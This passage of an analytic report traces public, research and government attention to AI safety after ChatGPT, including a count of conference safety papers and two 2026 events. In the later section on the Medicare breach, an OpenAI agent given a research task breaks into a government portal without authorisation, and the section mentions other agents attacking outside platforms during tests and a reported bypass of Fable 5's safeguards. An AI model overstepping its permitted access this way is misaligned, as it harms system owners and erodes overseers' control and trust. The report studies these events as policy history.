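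Critics of the warnings also had respected research behind them. The pause letter cited a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of large language models. Gebru and her co-authors published a reply that rejected the letter's focus on hypothetical dangers and asked for attention to harms AI was already causing. Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed both groups' concerns. It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and it also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

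### How much of the attention lasted

Grady and Castro's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (May 2023) called the alarm about AI a familiar kind of "tech panic" and advised policymakers to hold off on new rules until it passed. Three years later, public unease had not faded, and some surveys found that it had grown. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in August 2023 (TechSpot, 2026). Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 47% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 30% of Americans are angry about AI, up from 19% in late 2024, and that 59% want strict regulation.

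By contrast, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, according to the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. A fall that steep deserves some caution, because answers about an unfamiliar danger depend heavily on how the question is worded. But Google searches fit the same trend, with interest in existential risk from AI rising sharply in the spring of 2023 and dropping back by the end of that year.

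Extinction, the part of the subject that most concerned the scientists in 2023, lost much of its audience, and a British trial from March 2026 suggests one reason. The Social Change Lab, a research group, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. On a scale where environmental damage scored 100 and job losses 58, human extinction scored 14. AI as a whole has not gone through Downs's issue-attention cycle, perhaps because people keep encountering it at work and on their phones.

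Government interest cooled more visibly. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The repeal is weaker evidence of fading attention than it seems, because the Republican platform had promised it six months earlier. It resulted from an election and the party's view of regulation. The next president can also revoke an executive order without Congress, which makes such orders easy to undo. American policy changed direction again in 2026.

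Britain moved the same way, though without a comparable reversal of party policy. A week before Trump's decision, the Labour government published a plan by Matt Clifford to benefit economically from AI. Clifford had helped set up the AI Safety Institute under the Conservatives, as the sociologist Gina Neff pointed out on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In February 2025 both Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, the second successor to the Bletchley summit. The Paris summit had "action" in its title instead of "safety". Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month.

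The institute survived the new name and the change of government, as Downs would have expected of an agency founded during a period of alarm, but it lacks authority in an emergency. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) recommends that governments give such institutes formal powers to respond to an AI crisis, beyond advising and monitoring, and decide beforehand what conditions would trigger emergency decisions. It also recommends building the technical means to shut down a dangerous model. These measures, none of which governments had ready in 2023, would prepare them for the next policy window.

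## Whether the growth in AI safety papers can be traced to ChatGPT

Research on AI safety kept growing after politicians' interest in it had cooled. Safety papers made up 1.0% of papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2022 and 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 share is about twice what the trend before ChatGPT predicts, and most of the excess appeared between 2023 and 2024, when papers responding to the release would be expected. But researchers also gained other powerful models to study and new sources of funding in those years, and counts that define AI safety more broadly show a much smaller change.

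### A count of 55,794 papers

The conference figures come from a 2026 classification of every paper accepted at ICML and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class was fairly narrow, covering risks from the most advanced models and from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model put 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2%) in this class.

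| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Change on previous year | Share predicted by 2019–2022 trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | | |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | ×2.1 | |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | ×0.9 | |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | ×1.4 | |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | ×1.6 | 1.4% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | ×2.7 | 1.9% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | ×1.5 | 2.8% |
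| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | ×1.4 | 3.9% |

The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which meets at the end of the year. The three conferences have had similar safety shares, so this probably makes little difference.

Conference acceptance is a good measure of legitimacy among researchers, because reviewers from the whole field decide what gets in. It is a poorer measure of how much safety research exists, since much of it appears only in workshops, company reports, preprints and blog posts. If researchers began submitting work that they would once have posted online, the number of accepted papers would rise without any increase in research, though the rise would still be a sign of growing legitimacy.

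### Growth beyond the earlier trend

Between 2019 and 2022 the safety share rose from 0.333% to 0.960%. The average yearly growth was therefore

(0.960 / 0.333)^(1/3) ≈ 1.42

and four more years at that rate would give

0.960% × 1.42^4 ≈ 3.9%

The actual share in 2026 was 8.3%. In papers, the trend predicts about 470 and the conferences accepted 999.

Growth in 2024 accounts for about nine tenths of the gap between the trend and the outcome. The share grew 2.7-fold between 2023 and 2024, then by factors of 1.5 and 1.4 in the next two years, which is roughly the old rate. If it had grown by a factor of 1.42 in 2024, and everything else had stayed the same, it would have reached about 4.4% in 2026.

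Whether growth returned to normal depends on whether it is measured proportionally or in percentage points. The share rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year before 2022 and by about two a year after 2024. The proportional measure suits a field in which each paper prompts others, while the percentage-point measure better reflects how many researchers had to change subject.

The prediction for 2026 is fragile because the early counts are small. If the conferences had accepted five safety papers in 2019 instead of nine, the same arithmetic would predict 8.6%, slightly more than the actual share. With thirteen papers, it would predict 2.4%. Starting the trend in 2020 gives 1.8%. Small errors by the language model also matter, since wrongly classifying one in every 200 other papers as safety papers would have added about 25 papers in 2022, when the total was only 48.

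The jump in safety papers is much more certain than its cause. The conferences accepted 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024, when growth at the old rate would have produced about 193. Chance variation in counts of that size is far too small to explain the difference.

### Whether the delay fits

Conferences publish papers long after researchers begin the work. ICLR's 2023 call for papers set a deadline of 28 September 2022, and reviewers' reports came out on 4 November, almost four weeks before ChatGPT's release. Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary* lists 1,575 accepted papers for ICLR 2023, about a quarter of that year's total for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. ICML's deadline in late January 2023 left researchers eight weeks to respond to ChatGPT. Only NeurIPS, with a deadline in May, gave them several months.

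One would therefore expect little effect in 2023, and there was little. That year had 101 safety papers, compared with about 90 predicted from the trend. The deadline for ICLR's 2024 meeting was 28 September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release (ICLR, 2023). ICML and NeurIPS had later deadlines, so everyone who wrote a 2024 paper had time to react.

Researchers can post preprints as soon as they finish writing, so any effect of ChatGPT should have appeared in preprints before conference papers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field built from records of grants, organisations and papers, searched the preprint server arXiv for phrases specific to safety and counted each paper once. It found 351 papers in 2021, 427 in 2022 and 890 in 2023. The number more than doubled in the first year after ChatGPT, a year before the conference share jumped. This is the order one would expect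 if something around the turn of 2023 drew researchers in.

ChatGPT may not have caused the growth. Work prompted by GPT-4 or by the scientists' warnings in the spring of 2023 would also have reached the 2024 conferences, and yearly counts can't separate events a few months apart. The preprint search also relies on today's vocabulary, so some of the growth it shows may come from older kinds of work being given newer names. The series includes only one year of growth before ChatGPT's release.

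### What broader definitions show

Other counts include far more kinds of research. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), used keywords to find papers on "security and safety" at six conferences, including the three in the classification.

| Papers | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow classification, three conferences | 31 | 48 | 101 | 370 | 744 |
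| Security and safety keywords, six conferences (Stanford HAI) | 215 | 285 | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Safety phrases, preprints (*A Genealogy of AI Safety*) | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |

The keyword count also jumps between 2023 and 2024, so the jump is probably not just an artefact of the language model's judgements. But the keyword count for 2025 is only 28% above its earlier trend, whereas the count under the narrow classification is more than double its own trend. The keyword count was 162 in 2019, and its growth up to 2022 would have taken it to about 500 in 2025, compared with the actual 641.

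Accepted papers at the three large conferences grew by a factor of about 2.5 between 2022 and 2025, while the keyword count grew by a factor of 2.2. The two figures cover different sets of conferences, but together they suggest that security and safety, broadly defined, gained almost no share.

Fairness is a useful comparison because researchers had been working on it for years and the interest in ChatGPT was not mainly about fairness. Reuel (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* that the number of papers on fairness and bias rose from 212 to 408 between 2023 and 2024, almost the same proportional rise as for security and safety. Part of the increase in safety papers may therefore be due to wider interest in the social effects of AI, or to larger conferences. But ChatGPT could also have contributed to that wider interest, so fairness is not a clean control.

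The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines AI safety research as any research on making AI systems work as intended in real conditions with few harmful side effects, including work on robustness to bad data, explainability, undesired bias and testing. ETO trained a classifier to imitate its staff's judgements and ran it on English-language AI articles.

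ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, with an especially big jump in 2023. The share was still about 2% because AI research as a whole had also been growing quickly.

More recent data suggest a slightly higher share. According to ETO's *AI safety* page, American researchers contributed to 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. A similar calculation from ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.8 million articles, so safety made up roughly 3%. But ETO revised its underlying data between editions, so the increase from 2% to 3% may not be real growth. ETO also considered an article's year of publication as a clue for its classifier, which could produce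 part of a rise in the results.

These counts are consistent with the conference figures. The narrow classification found 370 papers in 2024, while ETO's total averages more than 9,000 a year, so the narrow field could multiply several times without noticeably changing the broad total. How much AI safety has grown, and how large a part of AI research it is, depend on the definition, so claims about either should specify which one they use. The jump after ChatGPT was in work on advanced models and misalignment.

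### Newcomers wrote most of the new papers

A second analysis searched the conference papers' first pages and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, including the safety-minded AI companies. Five of the nine safety papers named at least one of these in 2019, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers whose text was available in 2026. The yearly total grew by 945 papers between those years, and papers that named none of them accounted for about 800 of the increase.

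The method misses an estimated 10% of affiliations, too few to change the result. The list of organisations is a more serious limitation, because a university group can work on safety for years without belonging to any of them. The figures therefore show that growth came from outside the dedicated institutions, but not that every author was new to the subject.

Staff numbers support the same conclusion. AI safety organisations had an estimated 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Their technical staff only doubled, from 300 to 600, while safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744. The technical staff could not have written all of these papers without becoming many times more productive.

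The number of technical staff also shows no obvious break at ChatGPT's release. It began to rise quickly around 2020, and steady growth of 21% a year fits the whole period from 2010 to 2025 fairly well. A 2022 model predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, and the later estimate was 620, but some of that difference may come from a more complete list of organisations. Policy and advocacy staff grew from about 100 to 500 in three years, and their growth accelerated around 2023. The release seems to have affected hiring for policy work more than for technical research.

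Some people in the field are unimpressed by the newcomers' work. The post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, collected by following citations from about 350 starting papers. Its author, a former financial trader new to the field, thinks that most of the papers in it are not substantive and that academics write them to build careers rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

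That is one person's impression, and it concerns usefulness rather than legitimacy. If it is right, it is evidence of acceptance, because safety papers can only help an academic career if reviewers and hiring committees value them.

### Models that researchers could study

The most obvious rival explanation is that researchers finally had large language models to experiment on. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that the number of articles on these models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024. Research on any subject involving them would have grown too, even if the public had never heard of ChatGPT.

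The topics of the safety papers fit this explanation. Between 2020 and 2022 the most common topic was adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a system, which researchers could investigate with ordinary image classifiers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, overtook it in 2023. Over the whole period, 28% of the safety papers were about interpretability and another 20% were about methods for training models to behave as intended.

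ChatGPT was of little use for interpretability research because OpenAI did not publish its weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Researchers could question the chatbot but not examine its internal workings. For that they needed open weights, which Meta made much easier to get when it gave researchers access to LLaMA in February 2023 and released Llama 2 for general download that July. A laboratory could then study a fairly capable language model on its own computers, much as researchers had been able to download ProPublica's data on COMPAS.

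Interpretability preprints grew by about half in 2023, doubled in 2024 and grew 2.6-fold in 2025, according to figures from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. If publicity about ChatGPT had been the main cause, growth should have been steepest straight after its release. The gradual acceleration looks more like a response to better models and tools. However, ChatGPT's success may have encouraged Meta and others to release their models, which would make open weights partly an effect of ChatGPT.

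The number of preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rose from 43 in 2022 to 275 in 2023 and 1,010 in 2024. OpenAI had used RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgements, for ChatGPT, and the release showed how much the method could improve a language model. This is the clearest link between ChatGPT and a body of papers, but RLHF was ceasing to be specifically a safety topic. Companies with chatbots now wanted to use it, and much of the new work aimed to make models more helpful.

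### Money

New funding only loosely matches the timing of the growth in papers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists $242 million in grants for 2022 and 2023 and $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026. Much of the later money came from governments, including Britain's, and some of it was in announced budgets that agencies had not yet spent. Research grants usually take a year or more to yield accepted papers, so programmes that began in late 2023 can't explain many of the papers submitted for the 2024 conferences.

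Private funding for AI safety was in trouble when the growth in papers began. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, had given at least $18.7 million to AI safety in 2022 before the exchange collapsed in November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy, long the field's main private funder, spent about $82 million on technical safety in 2021 and between $28 million and $50 million in 2024, depending on the method of counting.

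The topics with the most grant money also weren't the ones with the most papers. The history found only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, the most popular topic at the conferences. It found $97 million for evaluations, which test what models can do, but the conferences accepted only 55 papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Company salaries and general university grants can also pay for interpretability without being labeled as such, so the $1 million figure understates its funding. Still, new grants probably did more to sustain the growth after 2024 than to start it.

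### New names for old work

Some of the growth may come from researchers describing familiar work as AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, that databases had listed by 1 November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, also ordinary problems in reliability engineering. Others dealt with controlling machines in uncertain surroundings or defending them against attack. The yearly number of papers had been rising since 2016, which the review attributes partly to the spread of deep learning.

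Many researchers thus had work they could present as safety research once the term became attractive. The conference classification relies on titles and abstracts, so this relabeling can change a paper's class even if the research is the same. A paper on explaining a model's decisions might go into the reliability class in 2021, but into the safety class in 2024 if its abstract had an added sentence about misalignment.

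Stanford HAI's figures are consistent with some of the growth coming from researchers relabelling existing work. "Responsible AI", which combines fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, has stayed at about 8% of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2019. If that share stayed constant while safety grew from 1% to 6%, researchers were either moving into safety from neighbouring subjects or changing what they called their work. Papers on transparency and explainability fell from 393 to 355 between 2023 and 2024, while safety papers on interpretability were multiplying.

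Renaming existing work as safety research can't explain all of the growth. About a fifth of the safety papers concern red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) or safeguards against misuse. Much of this work deals with people talking a chatbot into giving dangerous answers, a problem that hardly existed in 2019. A fairer test would give specialists only the methods and results of papers from different years, with dates removed, and ask which papers were about safety. If the 2024 jump largely disappeared, that would suggest it came from a change in language.

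### Problems that were ready beforehand

Earlier safety papers help explain why so many outsiders could respond within about a year. They gave newcomers named problems, methods to improve on and results to compare with their own. "Scalable oversight", one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is the topic of 164 of the conference papers. But most of the earlier papers had been available for years, so they can't explain why growth accelerated in 2024.

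The topics that grew most had both an established research question and models on which to test it. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal decision-maker would behave, is one of the oldest parts of the field, but it offers little to test on a language model and accounts for only 27 of the 2,328 papers. Research on AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, does offer experiments, but its agenda took shape only in 2023 and it has nine papers.

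This also helps explain why researchers' support for safety research in surveys rose mostly before ChatGPT, while their papers on it came mostly after. They could support the research in a survey without doing any themselves, but to publish they needed experiments that reviewers would accept. For most researchers, those experiments became practical only with capable language models.

ChatGPT probably sped up the growth in AI safety papers by drawing so much attention to language models and making RLHF famous. Without it, GPT-4 and the first open models would still have appeared within a few months, and the growth would most likely have come no more than a year or so later. If those models had never been built, ChatGPT's publicity alone would have produced far fewer papers.

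## Whether demonstrated danger moved governments more than ChatGPT did

Two events in 2026 did more than ChatGPT's release to show that AI could be dangerous. In April, Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had broken into a government website. President Biden's order on AI had come eleven months after ChatGPT's release. President Trump, who had revoked that order, signed his own eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, and Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator less than seven weeks after the breach became public. But the American measures were almost entirely about cybersecurity, and the Australian ones are not yet law.

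### A danger announced by its developer

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the company reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under an arrangement it called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let only selected organisations use the model, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

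The announcement fits part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it was sudden and suggested that great harm was possible. But the model had not harmed anyone, and the people at risk were all computer users, who are hardly a definable community. Unlike Farman and his colleagues, who had nothing to sell when they reported the ozone loss, Anthropic had made the model it was warning about and stood to gain from looking both more advanced and more responsible than its rivals.

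Britain ran its own tests. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" at a time when AI systems were already quickly getting better at hacking. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

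The size of the jump depends on the skill. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates finding a flaw from writing code that exploits it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models because they used results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

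The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a code library whose maintainers had already checked it with other AI tools.

Epoch AI concluded that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model were more than hype. Anthropic's warning was therefore well founded on exploits but less certain on discovery. Epoch AI published its review on 11 June, nine days after Trump signed his order, so it can't have influenced that decision. On 20 May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some security specialists thought the reaction was overblown, but officials in several countries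 had already met banks to assess the risks.

### How the American government changed course

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI official, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". By early May 2026 the same administration was discussing government reviews of new models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

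The administration was still undecided in late May, when it abruptly postponed a nearly identical version of the order (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Trump signed the order on 2 June. It told agencies to develop cybersecurity standards for advanced models (Reuters, *Trump signed order to promote advanced AI innovation and security*, 2026). It also asked companies to submit models voluntarily for up to 30 days of testing before release, a period that lobbying had reportedly cut from 90 days (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The order explicitly stated that it created no power to require licences, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

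Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of the model with extra safeguards, on 9 June. It responded to the order by switching off both models for every customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the directive by raising concerns with the White House. The government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and the risk was no different from that of other models on the market.

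On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions altogether. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) recalls mentioning nearly a decade of work on AI policy to someone from the national security world, who laughed and said, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." Rinehart considers the remark fundamentally true. It is literally false, because in 2023 Britain held a summit on AI and Biden signed an executive order on it. The remark is more believable as a description of American national security officials, though one anonymous joke is weak evidence even for that.

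The timing is better evidence. The Trump administration had spent more than a year reducing oversight of AI, and it began to reverse course within about a month of Anthropic's announcement. Something similar would probably have happened later without Mythos. An earlier Anthropic model had found more than 500 flaws in open-source software in February, and if Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, a rival would have matched it by about the end of 2026.

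The directive of 12 June is harder to interpret, because the administration was already in a legal battle with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the concern that a government can use export controls to discipline a company as well as to improve safety. But the dispute can't be the whole explanation for the directive, since OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models that month, reportedly at the government's request.

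Biden's order was stronger on paper than Trump's because its reporting rules were compulsory, but the Biden administration never made a company withdraw a model that customers were already using. The Commerce Department could force such a withdrawal within days because it already had the power to control exports.

ChatGPT also contributed to the response to Mythos. The British institute that tested the model and the American centre that now reviews new ones both grew out of the policy steps of 2023. Without these two bodies, governments would have had to rely even more on Anthropic's account.

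### The Medicare breach

The second event began when OpenAI gave an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, a routine request to research medical spending. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

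OpenAI did not notice the breach for 54 days. It found the Medicare incident around 11 August, in a review of its agents' past behaviour that it began after some of them attacked several outside platforms during tests in July. It waited another 30 days before telling Australia, which it did on 10 September by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 24 September, fourteen weeks after the breach.

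Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, finds it shocking that OpenAI notified the Australian government through a public inbox. The company had about 75 employees in Australia and a lobbying firm in regular contact with ministers' offices, so it knew how to reach the right people. The deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before the notification, though it isn't clear what Altman knew then.

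The direct harm was small. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and the government has found no evidence that it accessed patient records. Stone asked how much staff time the investigation had taken and how much work it had delayed, but nobody could say. Albanese called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026.

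On 10 November the Australian government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator would be able to penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. Ministers also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, including one to consider changing the criminal law. The changes could include a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

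On mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, the full review, which the government published later, is more cautious than the announcement. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, describes OpenAI's disclosure as "inadequate" but recommends only that the government "consider" making such reporting mandatory. The reviewers also criticised the government's procedures, which worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for an incident like this one. As a result, officials were slow to consider what it meant for policy.

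As of early December, the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) notes that ministers had forecast national standards for AI and data centres before the breach. But they announced the regulator and raised the possible criminal offence only after it, so the breach probably made a planned law tougher.

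### The agent and the worm

The breach resembles the Morris worm of 1988. In both cases, a program got into computers without permission, though its makers apparently meant no harm. They differed greatly in how people found out and in what governments could do about it.

| | Morris worm, 1988 | OpenAI agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Morris released it deliberately but said he meant no harm | OpenAI asked for spending figures and did not intend a break-in |
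| Damage | Slowed somewhere between 1,000 and 6,000 machines | Reached non-public data on one portal |
| Detection | Within hours, by users of the affected machines | After 54 days, by OpenAI |
| Reporting | Users did not know whom to tell | OpenAI emailed a public inbox after 30 more days |
| Response | CERT within about two weeks | A taskforce and review within weeks; a regulator planned |

People noticed the worm because it slowed down the machines it infected. The agent disrupted nothing, so Australia learned of it only when OpenAI chose to disclose it. This didn't meet Birkland's condition that officials and the public find out at the same time, and it gave the company some control over the timing. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would publicise the breach before they were ready.

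The difference in reporting also affected the remedy. In 1988 people needed somewhere to send a warning, and DARPA could provide that by setting up CERT, without a new law. Australia already had such a place in 2026, but OpenAI had no clear duty to report to it promptly. Creating a duty with penalties takes legislation, which largely explains why Australia's main response will take longer than CERT did.

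Intent is another legal difficulty. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot intend or know anything. A prosecutor would have to prove the company's intent or knowledge, which is very hard if the agent did something that nobody at the company had foreseen. The proposed offence of failing to prevent harm would avoid this problem, because the test would be whether the company had taken reasonable precautions.

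### Whether warning shots bring adequate action

AI governance researchers call such events "warning shots". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines a warning shot as an AI emergency that makes the world much more aware of the risks from advanced AI. This definition counts only events that did raise awareness, a restriction Birkland avoided by referring to "potential" focusing events. The term is more useful if it covers any incident or demonstration, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people of larger dangers. Researchers can then check whether it did.

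The hopeful argument is that AI will probably cause small harms before large ones, people who ignored abstract warnings will believe what they have seen, and governments will then act in time to prevent something worse. The response to Mythos supports the claim that people will believe what they have seen. Within weeks, officials who had mocked fears about AI were asking to test new models. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi was glad that "key people believe it now". Australia's reviewers similarly called the breach a "galvanising opportunity" to prepare for bigger incidents.

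Sceptics reply that people interpret new evidence through their existing beliefs, and many did in 2026. Yann LeCun, who had long rejected talk of extinction, blamed the June directive on "ridiculous fear mongering" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also thought Anthropic had invited the controls, but he objected to the centralisation of power over computing. Amodei saw Mythos as proof that the law should require outside testing. In Australia, a Greens senator responded to the Medicare breach by calling for a moratorium on new data centres, although the breach had nothing to do with building them.

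The Trump administration did change its policy, so this reply goes too far if it means that events never change minds. But the administration did so by treating Mythos as a matter of national security, which it already cared about. Officials could worry about foreign hackers without conceding anything to the people they had called doomers.

The last step of the hopeful argument is the weakest, because governments can act quickly and still choose the wrong measures. The 12 June directive cut off security specialists in allied countries who were using Mythos to protect their own systems. The European Union had gained access in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later. Chatham House also criticised the frequent policy changes for making international cooperation harder.

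The Stimson Center argues that governments are learning the wrong lesson by focusing on who may use powerful models. It cites an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the most advanced closed ones by only six to nine months, so restrictions on a model like Mythos soon stop working. Repairing software and replacing old systems would help for longer, yet the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the main federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. Uren (2026) likewise argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is too late to keep these capabilities from attackers.

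A delay of six to nine months can still be valuable if defenders use it, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but objects to relying on restrictions in the long run. The voluntary 30-day review does little to address that objection.

Barnett and Scher leave open whether governments will respond well to an AI emergency, and they list how to learn "the right lessons" from one among the questions that still need research. The events of 2026 suggest they were right to leave this open. The United States and Australia both reacted quickly, but the United States used export powers it already had, and Australia built on a law it was already planning. Neither event was a catastrophe, so we can't infer from them how governments would respond to one.

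### Cybersecurity or AI safety

Mythos mainly led governments to take AI-assisted hacking seriously. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a summary of Trump's order, describes cybersecurity standards and stronger defences for government networks. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) reports a joint warning in June from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. The agencies told organisations to strengthen basic security because AI was shortening the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, also responded to Mythos almost entirely with proposals for better cyber defence.

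A government can adopt all of these measures without believing that people might lose control of AI. On 10 June, Amodei tried to broaden the discussion by calling for mandatory tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three. Two days later, the export directive turned attention back to who could use his company's models.

The Medicare breach is closer to the central concerns of AI safety, since nobody had told the agent to break in. PM&C's reviewers expect advanced AI systems to keep behaving in ways that are "difficult to predict, monitor and control". The department's reviewers also used the field's own vocabulary when they suggested mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents.

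Some experts who wanted a tough response did not regard the breach as a research problem. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said that OpenAI could have prevented it by disconnecting the computer from the internet, and called for the company's prosecution. Dana McKay of RMIT University thought it "a bit disingenuous" to call the agent misaligned, because developers program such models to overcome obstacles. On this view, the remedy is ordinary care and legal liability. Those measures would have been enough for this test, but companies also sell agents that need the internet to do their work. Researchers still need to find ways to keep those agents within their instructions.

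There is no sign yet that either event changed how researchers regard AI safety. The 2026 conference papers can't show such a change, because most of the research in them predates April.

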